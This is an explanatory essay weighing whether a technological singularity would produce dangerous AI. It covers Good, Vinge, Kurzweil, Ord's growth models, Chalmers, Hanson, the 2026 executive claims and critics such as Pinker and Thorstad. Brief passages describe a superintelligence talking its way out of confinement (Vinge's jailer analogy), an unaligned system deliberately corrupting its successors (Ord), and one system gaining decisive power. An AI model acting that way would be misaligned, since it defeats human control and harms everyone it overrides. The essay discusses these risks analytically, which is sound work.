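# Will a technological singularity produce dangerous AI? The arguments from conceivability, economic feedback and slowing progress

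## What a singularity would be, and why it is linked to dangerous AI

A technological singularity is a hypothesised point at which technological change, driven by machine intelligence, outruns human understanding or control. In the usual account, machines become good enough at AI research to build better machines, which build better ones in turn, until the people who began the process can no longer follow it. The idea matters to the debate about dangerous AI because nobody can fix a technology's faults in time if it changes faster than anyone can test it.

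The word "singularity" entered discussions of technological progress in *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, an obituary of the mathematician by his friend and colleague Stanislaw Ulam (1958). Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about how technology kept advancing faster and seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. Ulam's one-sentence paraphrase does not mention thinking machines. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a quantity stops having a finite value, as 1/x does when x shrinks to zero, but it is unclear how strictly von Neumann meant the term.

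### Three ideas under one name

At least three different ideas have since gone by the name, and people often run them together.

The oldest version of the idea is the intelligence explosion. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better machine than people can, and the better machine could do the same again, leaving human intelligence far behind. Good thought someone would probably build the first such machine in the twentieth century, but nobody did. His argument describes a mechanism but doesn't specify how much better each machine would be than the one before it, or how long the improvements would take. Most of the later mathematics is an attempt to fill that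 gap.

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge instead described the singularity as a limit on forecasting. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium, Vinge (1993) expected greater-than-human intelligence to arrive by one of four routes: AI, computer networks that "wake up", very close links between people and computers, or biological improvement of the brain. Its arrival would be a point at which "our models must be discarded", because people cannot work out what minds better than their own will do. Vinge reported that science-fiction writers had already run into this problem, finding an "opaque wall across the future" where they had once imagined galactic empires. Vinge wrote that it would be surprising if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

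The third idea is steady acceleration, and its best-known advocate is the inventor Ray Kurzweil. *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005), treats the history of technology as one smooth acceleration. Kurzweil estimates that the rate of progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century will hold something like 20,000 years of progress at the pace of the year 2000. The singularity is the stretch of this curve that is so steep it looks vertical to an ordinary human being, although Kurzweil states that the growth rates "remain finite" and that the mathematics contains no rupture. In this version, people merge with their technology and speed up along with it, so machines do not leave humanity behind.

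One part of Kurzweil's picture is questionable. The chapter places the early twenty-first century near the "knee of the curve", where an exponential trend turns explosive, but an exponential curve has no knee. It rises by the same percentage over any equal interval of time, and the place where it seems to bend upward depends on the graph's vertical scale.

According to Eliezer Yudkowsky, writing in 2007 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with the risks of advanced AI, the three ideas support each other only in their mild forms. Someone can consistently believe that technology feeds on itself, that smarter-than-human minds would make the future very strange, and that such minds would improve themselves. But the strong forms contradict each other. If Kurzweil is right that smooth curves let us date future inventions, then Vinge is wrong that the future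 is unpredictable past a certain point. And if Good's feedback loop happens, progress leaves the old curve, because the research then runs at the speed of transistors. Someone who extends today's chip trends to 2099, straight through the arrival of superhuman AI, contradicts both Vinge and Good.

So evidence for one idea may not be evidence for another. Decades of smooth improvement in computer chips fit Kurzweil's picture but are weak evidence about whether advances in AI research can speed up further advances. Similarly, the technology executives who declared in 2026 that the singularity had begun could have meant any of the three ideas. Good's mechanism matters most to the question of danger. Vinge's limit on prediction adds less than it first seems to. Yudkowsky illustrates it with the chess computer Deep Blue, whose moves you could predict only if you played as well as it did. But a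 spectator who can't predict any of the moves can still be very sure who will win.

### Four ways to grow

Talk of "exponential" progress covers several quite different curves, and only some of them have a singularity in the mathematician's sense. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from an equation that economists often use:

rate of growth of A = k × A^r

Here A is a measure of an AI system's capability, k is a constant, and r expresses how strongly current capability affects further growth. If r is 0, A gains the same amount every year, which is linear growth. If r is 1, A gains the same percentage every year, which is exponential growth, and each doubling takes as long as the last. If r is greater than 1, doubling A more than doubles the speed of improvement, so each doubling takes less time than the last, which is hyperbolic growth.

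Logistic growth adds an extra term to exponential growth, so the rate becomes kA − kA²/K, where K is a ceiling on A. While A is small, the extra term hardly matters and the curve looks exponential. As A nears K, the extra term cancels the growth and the curve flattens, forming an S.

In the table, all four curves start at 1 and reach 2 after two years. The hyperbola uses r = 2, and the logistic curve has a ceiling of 10.

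| Year | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.50 | 1.41 | 1.33 | 1.43 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.50 | 2.83 | 4 | 2.73 |
| 3.5 | 2.75 | 3.36 | 8 | 3.15 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | infinite | 3.60 |
| 8 | 5 | 16 | no meaningful value | 7.40 |
| 20 | 11 | 1,024 | no meaningful value | 9.97 |

After one year the hyperbola is the lowest of the four curves. During the first two years, ordinary measurement error would make it hard to tell which curve progress was following.

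The hyperbolic column also matches a thought experiment from 1985 by the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff, which Ord retells. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years, and suppose AI systems running on those computers take over the research that keeps the doublings coming. After the first doubling the digital researchers think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year. The one after that takes half a year, then a quarter. Add up 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on for ever and the total is 4, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. (In reality, as Ord points out, each doubling of chip speed has needed more labour and more capital than the one before.)

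Of these four curves, only the hyperbola has a singularity. The exponential passes a thousand at year 20 and will eventually pass any number, but it is finite on every date. Ord shows that some curves outside the table outpace every exponential and still never reach infinity at any date. Shrinking doubling times are therefore not enough to show that a singularity is coming. For example, a capability measure could grow by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after without ever reaching infinity.

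A population model that reached infinity in November 2026 is a good test of how to interpret such predictions. In 1960, the scientist Heinz von Foerster and two students fitted a hyperbola to about two thousand years of world population figures. Their formula amounts to dividing roughly 180 billion by the number of years left until 13 November 2026. It gives 2.7 billion people for 1960, which is fairly close, but 180 billion for November 2025. The real population was about 8 billion in 2023, according to *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025). After the 2026 date, the formula gives negative numbers of people, just as the hyperbola in the table gives −1 for year 8.

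The formula was more than a joke, though. IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) reports that in the 1970s and 1980s it was more accurate than many demographers' projections, and that the population diverged from it around 1993, as birth rates fell. Yakovenko, refitting the curve with modern data, finds that a hyperbola describes population well from 1700 to 2000 and then fails. The model therefore worked for three centuries and broke down close to its own singularity. One should expect this, because something a formula leaves out must take over by the date at which the formula reaches infinity.

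People who build such models for AI know this. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects a real infinity. AI systems improve in rounds, with each system helping to build its successor, and Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. However large the gains per round, Ord argues, capability can only reach infinity by a given date if infinitely many rounds fit in before it, so the generation time would have to shrink quickly towards zero. Rewriting the software around a model can take seconds, but designing a better training process takes months and developing a new generation of chip-making equipment takes decades. It seems unlikely that all of these times can shrink to nothing. Ord finds it plausible that growth in an explosion would be exponential at human speed, then accelerate as machines take over the work, settle into a much faster exponential once the rounds can get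 no shorter, and finally flatten as capability nears some ceiling.

That makes the infinite sort of singularity very improbable, which is only partly reassuring, because safety depends on how high AI capability rises and how fast. Good's and Vinge's arguments don't require infinite growth. If capability followed an S-curve and levelled off at a thousand times its starting point, AI would still leave everyone behind. If "singularity" means the moment when AI overtakes human intelligence, the growth leading up to it could even be linear, as *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) notes.

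### From acceleration to danger

None of this yet makes a singularity dangerous. The argument that it would be runs through four links.

A singularity would begin with machines doing AI research. This can happen by degrees, from AI systems that write some of the code to systems that do everything, and Ord counts the whole range as recursive self-improvement. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes a software loop, in which AI improves the programs and training methods, from loops in which AI improves chip technology or the factories that make chips. AI will probably automate the software loop first. That loop also has the shortest delays, because training a new model doesn't require construction.

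The next step is that progress accelerates. Good took this for granted, but it happens only if each improvement speeds up the search for the next one by more than the growing difficulty slows it down.

Capabilities would then grow faster than developers could test systems and correct their faults. Suppose a company needs three months to find out what a new system can do and whether it behaves as intended. If a new generation arrives every year, the company can finish testing long before the next one appears, but if one arrives every month, three newer generations will exist by the time the tests are done. Ord expects self-improvement to speed up the creation of risks relative to the work of reducing them through safety research, deliberation inside the company, and society's efforts to understand and respond. Bigger jumps between models would also remove the chance to learn from the mistakes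 of moderately powerful systems before very powerful ones exist.

Finally, systems with the wrong goals gain decisive power. An AI is "unaligned" if it pursues something other than what people meant it to pursue. Ordinarily, a faulty system does limited harm and its makers replace it. But Ord warns that a faulty system designing its own replacements could deliberately corrupt all of them. Acceleration also widens the gap between the leader and everyone else. On the exponential curve in the table, a rival half a year behind always has 84% of the leader's capability, but on the hyperbola the rival has 80% at year 2, half at year 3.5 and a third at year 3.75. A lead that used to be a commercial advantage might then let one system, or its owner, dictate terms to the rest.

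Vinge thought people could not keep such a machine locked up. He compared it to a person shut in a house by jailers who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. He also doubted that strict rules built into the machine would work, because rules strict enough to be safe would make it less able than a machine without them, and competition would favour the more dangerous machine. These arguments rest on analogies and guesses about incentives, so they show that confinement could fail, not that it must. Ord is more hopeful about politics and lists ways to restrain the process, including limits on how much capability may rise per month and compulsory pauses at set levels. Vinge expected laws of that kind only to ensure that somebody else built the machine first.

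The last link also requires the machines to have the wrong goals, which does not follow from acceleration. Good (1959) recognized this early. *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* describes machines designing better machines, leading to either a utopia or the extermination of the human race. Good wrote that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. He repeated the worry in the most famous sentence of the 1965 paper, which says that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". An article at Gizmodo points out that later writers have tended to drop this proviso. Kurzweil quotes the passage but stops just before it.

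The proviso is also strange because people are to learn how to control the machine from the machine itself, which helps only if it is already on their side. Yet Good opens the same paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

There are three main objections to this chain of reasoning. The first is that being able to imagine a singularity is no evidence that it will happen. This applies to the whole chain, but most strongly to the runaway acceleration, which has no precedent. The second comes from Martin Ford, who writes about automation and jobs. He argued that mass automation would destroy the wages people spend, and that this spending pays for more advanced technology. If so, the chain fails at the start, because nobody would finance the machines needed to take over AI research. The third objection is that innovation is already slowing and will level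 off. On this view, machines may do research, but progress would not speed up for long and would follow a logistic curve with a low ceiling. None of the three objections disputes that a powerful system with the wrong goals would be dangerous, and such a system might arrive without any acceleration.

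## The case that a singularity is likely

The most popular case for a singularity starts from a trend in computing that has continued through several changes of technology. Ray Kurzweil generalized that trend into a law of history and used it to predict when future developments would happen. The philosopher David Chalmers and the economist Robin Hanson argued for similar conclusions without relying on the trend. Chalmers considered what intelligent machines could build, and Hanson examined how abruptly economic growth has sped up in the past.

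### Kurzweil's law and his dates

Kurzweil (2001) argues in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* that progress speeds itself up in two ways. People use the best tools of one period to make the tools of the next, so each period's progress is faster. And when a technology becomes more cost-effective, people put more money and effort into it, which makes it improve faster still. Kurzweil also applies this to biological evolution, treating cells, DNA, brains and tools as stages of a single process.

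Kurzweil accepts that any one method of making computers faster eventually reaches a limit. In 2001 he expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019, but he thought another method would take over, as had already happened four times. Computing had moved from the electromechanical calculators of the 1890 US census to relays, then vacuum tubes, then separate transistors, then integrated circuits. He plotted how much speed $1,000 bought in 49 machines from across the twentieth century, and found that growth had continued through these changes and had sped up. The speed doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he was writing.

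This is good evidence about the price of computation. But the law is supposed to cover progress in general, and for that Kurzweil relies on a chart of milestones called "Countdown to Singularity". Its sources, listed in *Chart Countdown to Singularity*, range from studies of carbon particles in Greenland rocks more than 3.7 billion years old to the Computer History Museum's timeline. The chart's horizontal axis shows how long ago each milestone happened, and the vertical axis shows the time until the next one. Both scales are logarithmic, so each step is a factor of ten. The milestones fall roughly along a straight line, with shorter gaps between more recent ones. Agriculture came several thousand years before the wheel, for example, but the telephone came only a few decades before the computer.

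Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005), a review that agrees with most of the book, points out that this chart stops about thirty years before the book came out. The reviewer extended the line to the month before the review and found that world-changing inventions should by then have been arriving about a week apart. Kurzweil replied by email that nobody can validly extend a plot with two logarithmic axes. He said the chart shows only that the pace quickened in the past, and that a forecast needs an ordinary time axis.

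He is right about that, but we can learn little about the future from the chart. A line like this one means that the wait after each milestone is roughly a fixed fraction of the time between that milestone and the present. If so, infinitely many milestones fit in before the day someone draws the chart, whatever day that is, for the same reason that Solomonoff's shrinking doublings fit into four years. Some of the pattern may also come from the choice of milestones, since people remember recent inventions in more detail than ancient ones. The physicist Theodore Modis, whose data Kurzweil used, rejects Kurzweil's conclusion.

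Kurzweil's dates come from the computing trend instead. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the calculation from the book. In the early 2030s, $1,000 should buy about 10¹⁷ calculations per second. If the world spends a trillion dollars a year on computing, each year's new machines will add about 10²⁶ calculations per second, which is roughly Kurzweil's estimate for all living human brains together. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 should buy that much computing, so a year's production would have a billion times the capacity of all human brains. Kurzweil calls this the singularity and dates it to 2045.

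The choice of a billion is open to question because, as AI Impacts remarks, it is unclear why matching the whole of humanity in the 2030s would not be disruptive enough. The 2045 date also depends on computing power doubling faster than before. Going from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ takes about 30 doublings, and fitting them into some fifteen years means one every six months, twice the pace Kurzweil reported in 2001. At one doubling a year, the same calculation gives the early 2060s. Kurzweil kept the 2045 date even though, in a Science Friday radio interview about his 2024 book, he described the history of computing as an "absolutely straight line on a logarithmic graph", which would mean that the doublings are not speeding up.

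His other date, 2029, is for a machine that passes the Turing test, meaning that a judge who exchanges messages with it cannot tell it from a person. Kurzweil acknowledges that hardware alone would not achieve this. He expected the software to come from reverse-engineering the brain, because the resolution of brain scans was doubling every year. The leading AI systems of 2026 were instead built by machine learning on huge amounts of data, with little use of brain scans. His date may still turn out to be right, or even too late, though the method was different from the one he expected.

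### Chalmers's argument, premise by premise

Chalmers thinks hardware trends are a poor guide, because the hard part is finding the right algorithms. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, therefore builds an argument that works even if the dates are wrong by decades. It has three premises:

1. Human-level AI will exist before long.
2. Once it exists, AI that is more intelligent than any human will follow soon after.
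3. Once that exists, superintelligence will follow soon after.

He calls the three levels AI, AI+ and AI++. AI++ is at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so the claim is much weaker than Kurzweil's. Each premise also includes the condition "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that stops people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems, such as a war, a ban or a loss of interest.

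Chalmers supports the first premise by noting that the brain appears to be a machine, a physical system whose parts obey laws. People should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, and he counts such a simulation as human-level AI because he judges intelligence purely by behaviour. This sidesteps John Searle's objection that a simulated brain might have no real mind. Superintelligent behaviour would transform the world whether or not the system was conscious. Chalmers adds that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers, who have it, should manage it faster. A critic can still reply that the brain depends on something non-physical, or that evolution was extraordinarily lucky. Chalmers also admits that AI's pioneers have a long record of failed predictions. He gave better than even odds of human-level AI by 2100 but said he would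 be surprised to see it before 2040, a forecast that looks cautious from 2026.

The second premise depends on whether people can extend the method that produces the first human-level AI to create more intelligent systems. Human reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but doing it better would not produce geniuses, and a more accurate simulation of an ordinary brain would still be an ordinary brain. Developers can extend machine learning by improving the learning algorithm or training for longer. They built today's leading systems this way, so the premise has become stronger since Chalmers wrote. Anyone who denies it would have to believe that human intelligence happens to be at or near the highest level that people can create.

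The third premise is a more careful version of I. J. Good's intelligence explosion. Suppose people build a machine that is 10% more intelligent than they are, that machine builds one that is 10% more intelligent than itself, and so on. After 49 generations the machines would be more than 100 times as intelligent as people, and Chalmers suggests 100 times as a possible threshold for superintelligence. This assumes what he calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence lead to proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems.

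The argument depends on that thesis, as Chalmers says himself. He considers what happens if the gains shrink, so that a 10% improvement leads to one of 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. Each generation of machines would still be smarter than the last, but their intelligence would level off about 21% above the human level, without an explosion.

Chalmers replies that small differences in ability can make large differences to what gets designed. The gap between Alan Turing and an average person is small on the scale he has in mind, yet Turing helped to invent the computer. This is suggestive, but it is one example from within the human range, and it doesn't show whether small gains in ability would keep having large effects over dozens of generations of machines. His other reply is stronger. Even if intelligence rises only a little, machines that think much faster than people would produce some of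 the same effects.

He also shows that the argument doesn't depend on there being a single thing called "intelligence". It needs only one ability that amplifies itself and other abilities that rise with it. His example is programming. If people can write a program that programs better than they do, and that program can write a better one still, then programming ability will explode, along with any abilities that improve with it.

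### What could stop it

This version makes it easy to see where the argument could break, and Chalmers sorts the possibilities into three kinds of obstacle.

A structural obstacle would keep any ability from amplifying itself for long. Intelligence might have a ceiling not far above the human level, people might be unable to build anything smarter than themselves, or returns might diminish as in the 21% example. The objection that innovation is already slowing also points to a structural obstacle. If each new idea takes more effort than the last and smarter machines don't make up the difference, proportionality fails.

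A correlation obstacle exists if some machine ability grows explosively without improving the abilities people care about. Machines might become extremely good at programming, for example, without becoming much better at biology, persuasion or war. Chalmers regards whether this would happen as an open question. The answer affects how dangerous AI would be, because a system that only writes excellent code is a smaller threat than one that is also good at strategy.

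A manifestation obstacle keeps people from using an ability they have. Chalmers divides these obstacles into motives and circumstances. People might not want to build the machines or might forbid them, or they might lack the money or energy. The loss of incentives that Martin Ford describes is an obstacle of this kind, because engineers would still know how to build better machines even if nobody would pay for them.

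Ford could be entirely right and Chalmers's conclusion would still be true, because it holds only "absent defeaters". A change of policy or a new investor could also restore a lost incentive, but neither could lift a ceiling on intelligence. And consumer spending is only one motive for building intelligent machines; an arms race would not depend on it. When Chalmers discussed the subject with cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy, they agreed that their government would not try to prevent such machines, because a foreign power might then build them first.

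Chalmers expects that if anything stops an explosion, it will probably be motivation. The objection that imagining a singularity is no evidence for one doesn't fit any of his three kinds of obstacle, because it is a request for reasons to believe the premises rather than a claim that something would stop an explosion. Chalmers accepts that defenders must give those reasons, and he claims only a prima facie case, one that stands unless someone finds a good reason against it.

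### Hanson's jumps in growth

Runaway acceleration has no precedent among machines, but Hanson thinks economic history offers rough precedents. In *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008), he argues that the world economy has grown at a fairly steady pace for long periods and has twice switched to a far faster one.

For foragers, Hanson uses population as a stand-in for the economy, since most people lived near subsistence. Their numbers rose from about 10,000 to about 4 million over 2 million years. That 400-fold increase is between eight and nine doublings, so each took somewhat under 250,000 years on average. Farming economies doubled about every 900 years and industrial ones about every 15. Dividing each doubling time by the next gives the size of each jump in growth rate. Hanson then considers what would follow from another jump of similar size.

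| Era | Time for the economy to double | Speed-up over the previous era |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | about 250,000 years | – |
| Farming | about 900 years | about 250 times |
| Industry | about 15 years | 60 times |
| Next era, smaller jump | 3 months | 60 times |
| Next era, larger jump | 3 weeks | 250 times |

An economy that doubles every three months grows 16-fold in a year. One that doubles every three weeks grows about 100,000-fold.

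Hanson's article gives an even shorter doubling time, between a week and a month. That range is consistent with his earlier paper, *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998), which fitted curves to two million years of estimated world output. Hanson's preferred fit put the underlying doubling time of the industrial era at 6.3 years, with the economy still in the middle of a slow transition towards it. Dividing 6.3 years by 250 gives nine days, and dividing it by 60 gives five and a half weeks. But that transition should have made growth faster after 2000, and it didn't. According to the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, world output took 19 years to double, from 2000 to 2019, which is slower than Hanson's 15 years. On the evidence so far, the weeks and months in the table are a better estimate from his own method.

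The timing of the next jump in growth is harder to estimate. By Hanson's count, the economy doubled nine times in the foraging era, seven times in the farming era and ten times so far in the industrial era, so another jump is arguably overdue. If the industrial era lasts for 16 doublings, as the growth of animal brains did before humans appeared, the jump would come around 2075. Hanson tested his curves by fitting them only to data from before 1900 and comparing their predictions with actual growth in the twentieth century. One version predicted 35-fold growth, close to the actual 37-fold. The version he prefers predicted only 22-fold growth, because it put the industrial transition forty years too late.

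Hanson argues that an invention that replaced human labour could cause such a jump, because wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries. Most inventions improve only one part of the economy, which helps the whole only a little. Factories could make machine workers far faster than parents and schools can produce human ones. The cost of those workers would fall as fast as the cost of computing, and a growing economy would put more resources into improving computers. The machines wouldn't have to be smarter than people, so Hanson's singularity could happen even if Chalmers's third premise is false. Hanson thought it unlikely that a single machine would pull far ahead of the others and take over any time soon. He expected the first human-level machines to be copies of human brains, and he expected robots well integrated into the economy to have little reason to exterminate anyone.

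The evidence is the argument's weak point, because two jumps are a very small sample and the size of the first depends on population estimates for prehistory. *Testing My Growth Model*, a post on Robin Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, concedes that the data for the early eras are "pretty poor". It isn't settled that there were jumps at all. Open Philanthropy reads the same history as growth that kept accelerating as the economy got larger, which is closer to a hyperbola than to a series of steps. Hanson's steps fit the numbers better, with an average error of under 2% compared with 10% for a hyperbola that should have reached infinity in 2004, but they also have more adjustable parameters. In the discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, one commenter with their own growth model doubted that elaborate mathematics adds anything when the data are so bad.

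Hanson claims less than his headline figures suggest. He complained on Overcoming Bias that the magazine had made him "expect" a great discontinuity when his draft said that one "may" come, and in the abstract of the finished paper he writes only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new era. That seems about right. The history he presents is a reason not to dismiss sudden acceleration as absurd, since a farmer in 1700 would have found the industrial economy just as absurd, but it doesn't show whether AI will be the cause.

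### The declarations of 2026

In 2026 several technology executives said that the singularity had already begun. *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) collects their statements for Fortune magazine. These executives didn't all mean the same thing, and some gave no indication of what they meant.

Elon Musk made the claim in January and repeated it in July, in a post that contained only "We are in the Singularity" and a link. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said much the same on a podcast on 25 July, without defining the term. He had once found the idea so improbable that he and his colleagues joked about it over lunch, according to IBTimes UK's *What Is the Singularity*. He had written more carefully a year earlier, in a June 2025 essay that Shivam recalls in *AI singularity explained*. The essay described a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", which is Good's mechanism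 at a very early stage, and distinguished it from an AI that updates its own code with no human help.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind made a weaker claim in May, when he said humanity was "in the foothills of the singularity". Shivam reports that he also called the progress of AI agents a dress rehearsal for the singularity.

The brothers Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe, told their investors in August that the world had entered the singularity on 1 January. They conceded that the term was fuzzy, and their use of it is closest to Kurzweil's. Kahn reports that incorporations through Stripe's service for new companies more than doubled, and that sign-ups to Stripe rose 50% in a year, its biggest jump ever. The median business that joined in 2026 was earning 50% more than the median 2025 business had at the same stage. These figures are evidence that AI is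 making it easier to start a business, but they come from one company's customers over less than a year and don't directly measure whether AI is speeding up its own development.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave the fullest argument that a singularity is likely, in a lecture at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok on 17 October. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 477*, uses "singularity" in Vernor Vinge's sense and expects science as a whole to speed up. He believes the evidence became convincing in 2026. Anthropic's researchers now produce almost ten times as much code as they did in the company's first four years. AI systems supplied core insights for long-standing problems in mathematics, designed viruses from scratch, identified drug candidates and operated laboratory equipment. Clark says that for half a century countries have needed more and more researchers to get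 new ideas, and he expects AI to change that.

Clark's evidence is much better than the others', and it had grown stronger by the time he spoke. Earlier that month OpenAI had released 722 mathematical papers by an unreleased model, addressing more than 370 open problems. This shows that machines can do research at the frontier, which Vinge's singularity requires. But proving theorems quickly does not necessarily speed up the development of the next model. The evidence that AI is speeding up its own development is the increase in code, and ten times as much code does not necessarily mean ten times as much progress. Clark and Altman also run companies that benefit if people believe them, which is a reason to judge their claims by their evidence rather than their confidence.

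The most thorough rejection came in July from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*. He complained that none of the executives had defined the word, then tried several definitions himself. He argued that people have not merged with machines, as Kurzweil expects, and that technology has not escaped human control, because people could still switch the systems off. Nor has anyone built Good's ultraintelligent machine. Marcus chose ten tasks that he thinks an AI equal to the best humans should manage, and counted at most two that current systems could do. He found Hassabis's "foothills" a safer description and doubted that any singularity would come this decade. His count predates the mathematics of October, so it is somewhat out of date, but his complaint about definitions still applies to Musk.

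Shivam reports that other researchers replied through Business Insider. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who has long warned about AI, said, "Rapid progress is not itself the singularity." Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, doubted that even Altman believed the threshold had been crossed. A month earlier, Altman had said that AI might be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research by March 2028, which would be an odd forecast if AI had already taken over that work.

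Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who founded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, was less sure that anyone could tell whether the singularity had begun. He compared it to falling into a black hole, where a traveller crosses the point of no return without noticing anything unusual. Still, he saw only the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement, because current systems don't keep learning from their work. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* quotes him comparing today's AI to a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job".

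Bostrom's black hole analogy is a fair warning against using how ordinary life feels to judge whether a singularity has started. It applies less well to Good's mechanism, because outsiders could in principle check for signs of it, such as how much of a laboratory's research its machines do and whether each new system arrives sooner because of the last one. Bostrom and Russell disagree with Altman about whether the singularity has started, not about the idea itself. The philosopher David Thorstad lists both among the academics who have defended the singularity hypothesis.

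## The objection that imagining a singularity is no evidence for it

In June 2008 the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum published a special report on the singularity, which included Hanson's article on jumps in growth. It also included *Tech Luminaries Address Singularity*, a collection of views from well-known scientists and technologists. One of them, the psychologist Steven Pinker, saw "not the slightest reason to believe in a coming singularity". He argued that being able to visualize a future is not evidence that it is likely or even possible. When he was a child, futurists promised domed cities, underwater cities, mile-high buildings, nuclear-powered cars and commuting by jet-pack, and none of these arrived.

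Pinker accepts that machines could think. In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015), he counts among the great ideas in human history the idea that reasoning is a kind of calculation, which a physical device can carry out. He also wrote in 2008 that "sheer processing power is not a pixie dust that magically solves all your problems", but Kurzweil agrees that hardware is useless without the right software. The remaining objection is that people describe a future in detail, and then they or their readers treat the description as evidence that it will happen.

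### Extrapolation as wishful thinking

Someone who expects a singularity can reply that extending a measured trend is more than imagining. In *Singular Simplicity*, an essay for the same special report, the philosopher of science Alfred Nordmann (2008) answers that careless extrapolation is wishful thinking too. One of his two main examples is the brain–machine interface, which lets a person control a computer by brain activity alone. In 2002 people could send a computer 2 bits a minute this way, and four years later they could send 40, or about five letters. Enthusiasts concluded that such devices would be as fast as speech by 2020. Nordmann objected that they had ignored the critical limit, which was how hard people had to concentrate to send each bit. Researchers would have to know far more about which brain processes go with which thoughts to remove that limit.

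The enthusiasts were right about the direction of progress but wrong about the date, and Nordmann had identified a real obstacle that engineers later got around. The predicted date, 2020, passed without such a device. But in 2023, *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis*, by Francis Willett and colleagues, described a woman who had lost intelligible speech to a nerve disease and who communicated at 62 words a minute through electrodes in her brain. She tried to speak, and a machine-learning program decoded the attempt. Ordinary conversation runs at about 160 words a minute.

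His argument about Moore's law, the doubling of computing power every 18 to 24 months, is stronger. The law held for so long partly because chip makers adopted it as their plan and spent vast sums to keep up with it. A trend that people work to maintain in one industry is poor evidence that biotechnology or brain science will follow the same curve.

Nordmann also doubts that technology has been accelerating. His grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s, saw the arrival of electric light, cars, aeroplanes and antibiotics, and child mortality in industrialized countries fell by 80% in those years. Nordmann, who was born in 1956, could cite mainly computers and the birth-control pill. The mortality figure is good evidence that the earlier changes mattered. The comparison of inventions is weaker evidence, because it depends on who draws up the list. A reader who had at first shared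 Nordmann's impression listed the changes since about 1957 and found dozens, including heart pacemakers, container shipping and satellite navigation.

Nordmann thinks so many clever people believe the story because of the way experts now work together. Specialists are quick to doubt an extraordinary claim in their own field, but in a joint project the physiologist and the engineer have to take each other's word, and each hopes the combination will achieve wonders. IEEE Spectrum's *Waiting for the Rapture* suggests a simpler motive, the wish to escape death by moving one's mind into a computer. These may be fair accounts of the enthusiasts of 2008, but they fit less well in 2026, when many people who expect an intelligence explosion dread it. A motive for believing something is also no evidence that the belief is false.

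### How much evidence is enough

David Thorstad's version of the objection, in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), doesn't depend on anybody's motives. He grants for the sake of argument that "general intelligence" is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to the human level, but he attacks the assumption that growth will be very fast. He considers this an extraordinary claim, meaning one with a low prior probability (the probability it deserves before anyone looks at the particular evidence for it), so it needs strong evidence. It isn't enough that such growth is physically possible, that nothing we know rules it out, or that a few considerations suggest it.

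Thorstad uses figures to show how much the claim requires. If machine intelligence grew by 2% a year, a thousandfold increase would take almost 350 years. In a model from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in under 18 months, and reaches infinity at 18 months. The growth also has to last, and Thorstad cites the failed population formula as a warning against extending a curve just because it is rising fast.

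Bayes' rule can be used to calculate exactly how strong the evidence would have to be. The odds after seeing the evidence equal the starting odds multiplied by how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. To reach even odds, someone who gives a singularity a 1% chance, or odds of 1 to 99, needs evidence that is 99 times more likely in a world heading for one than in a world that isn't, while someone who starts at 10% needs evidence that is only nine times more likely.

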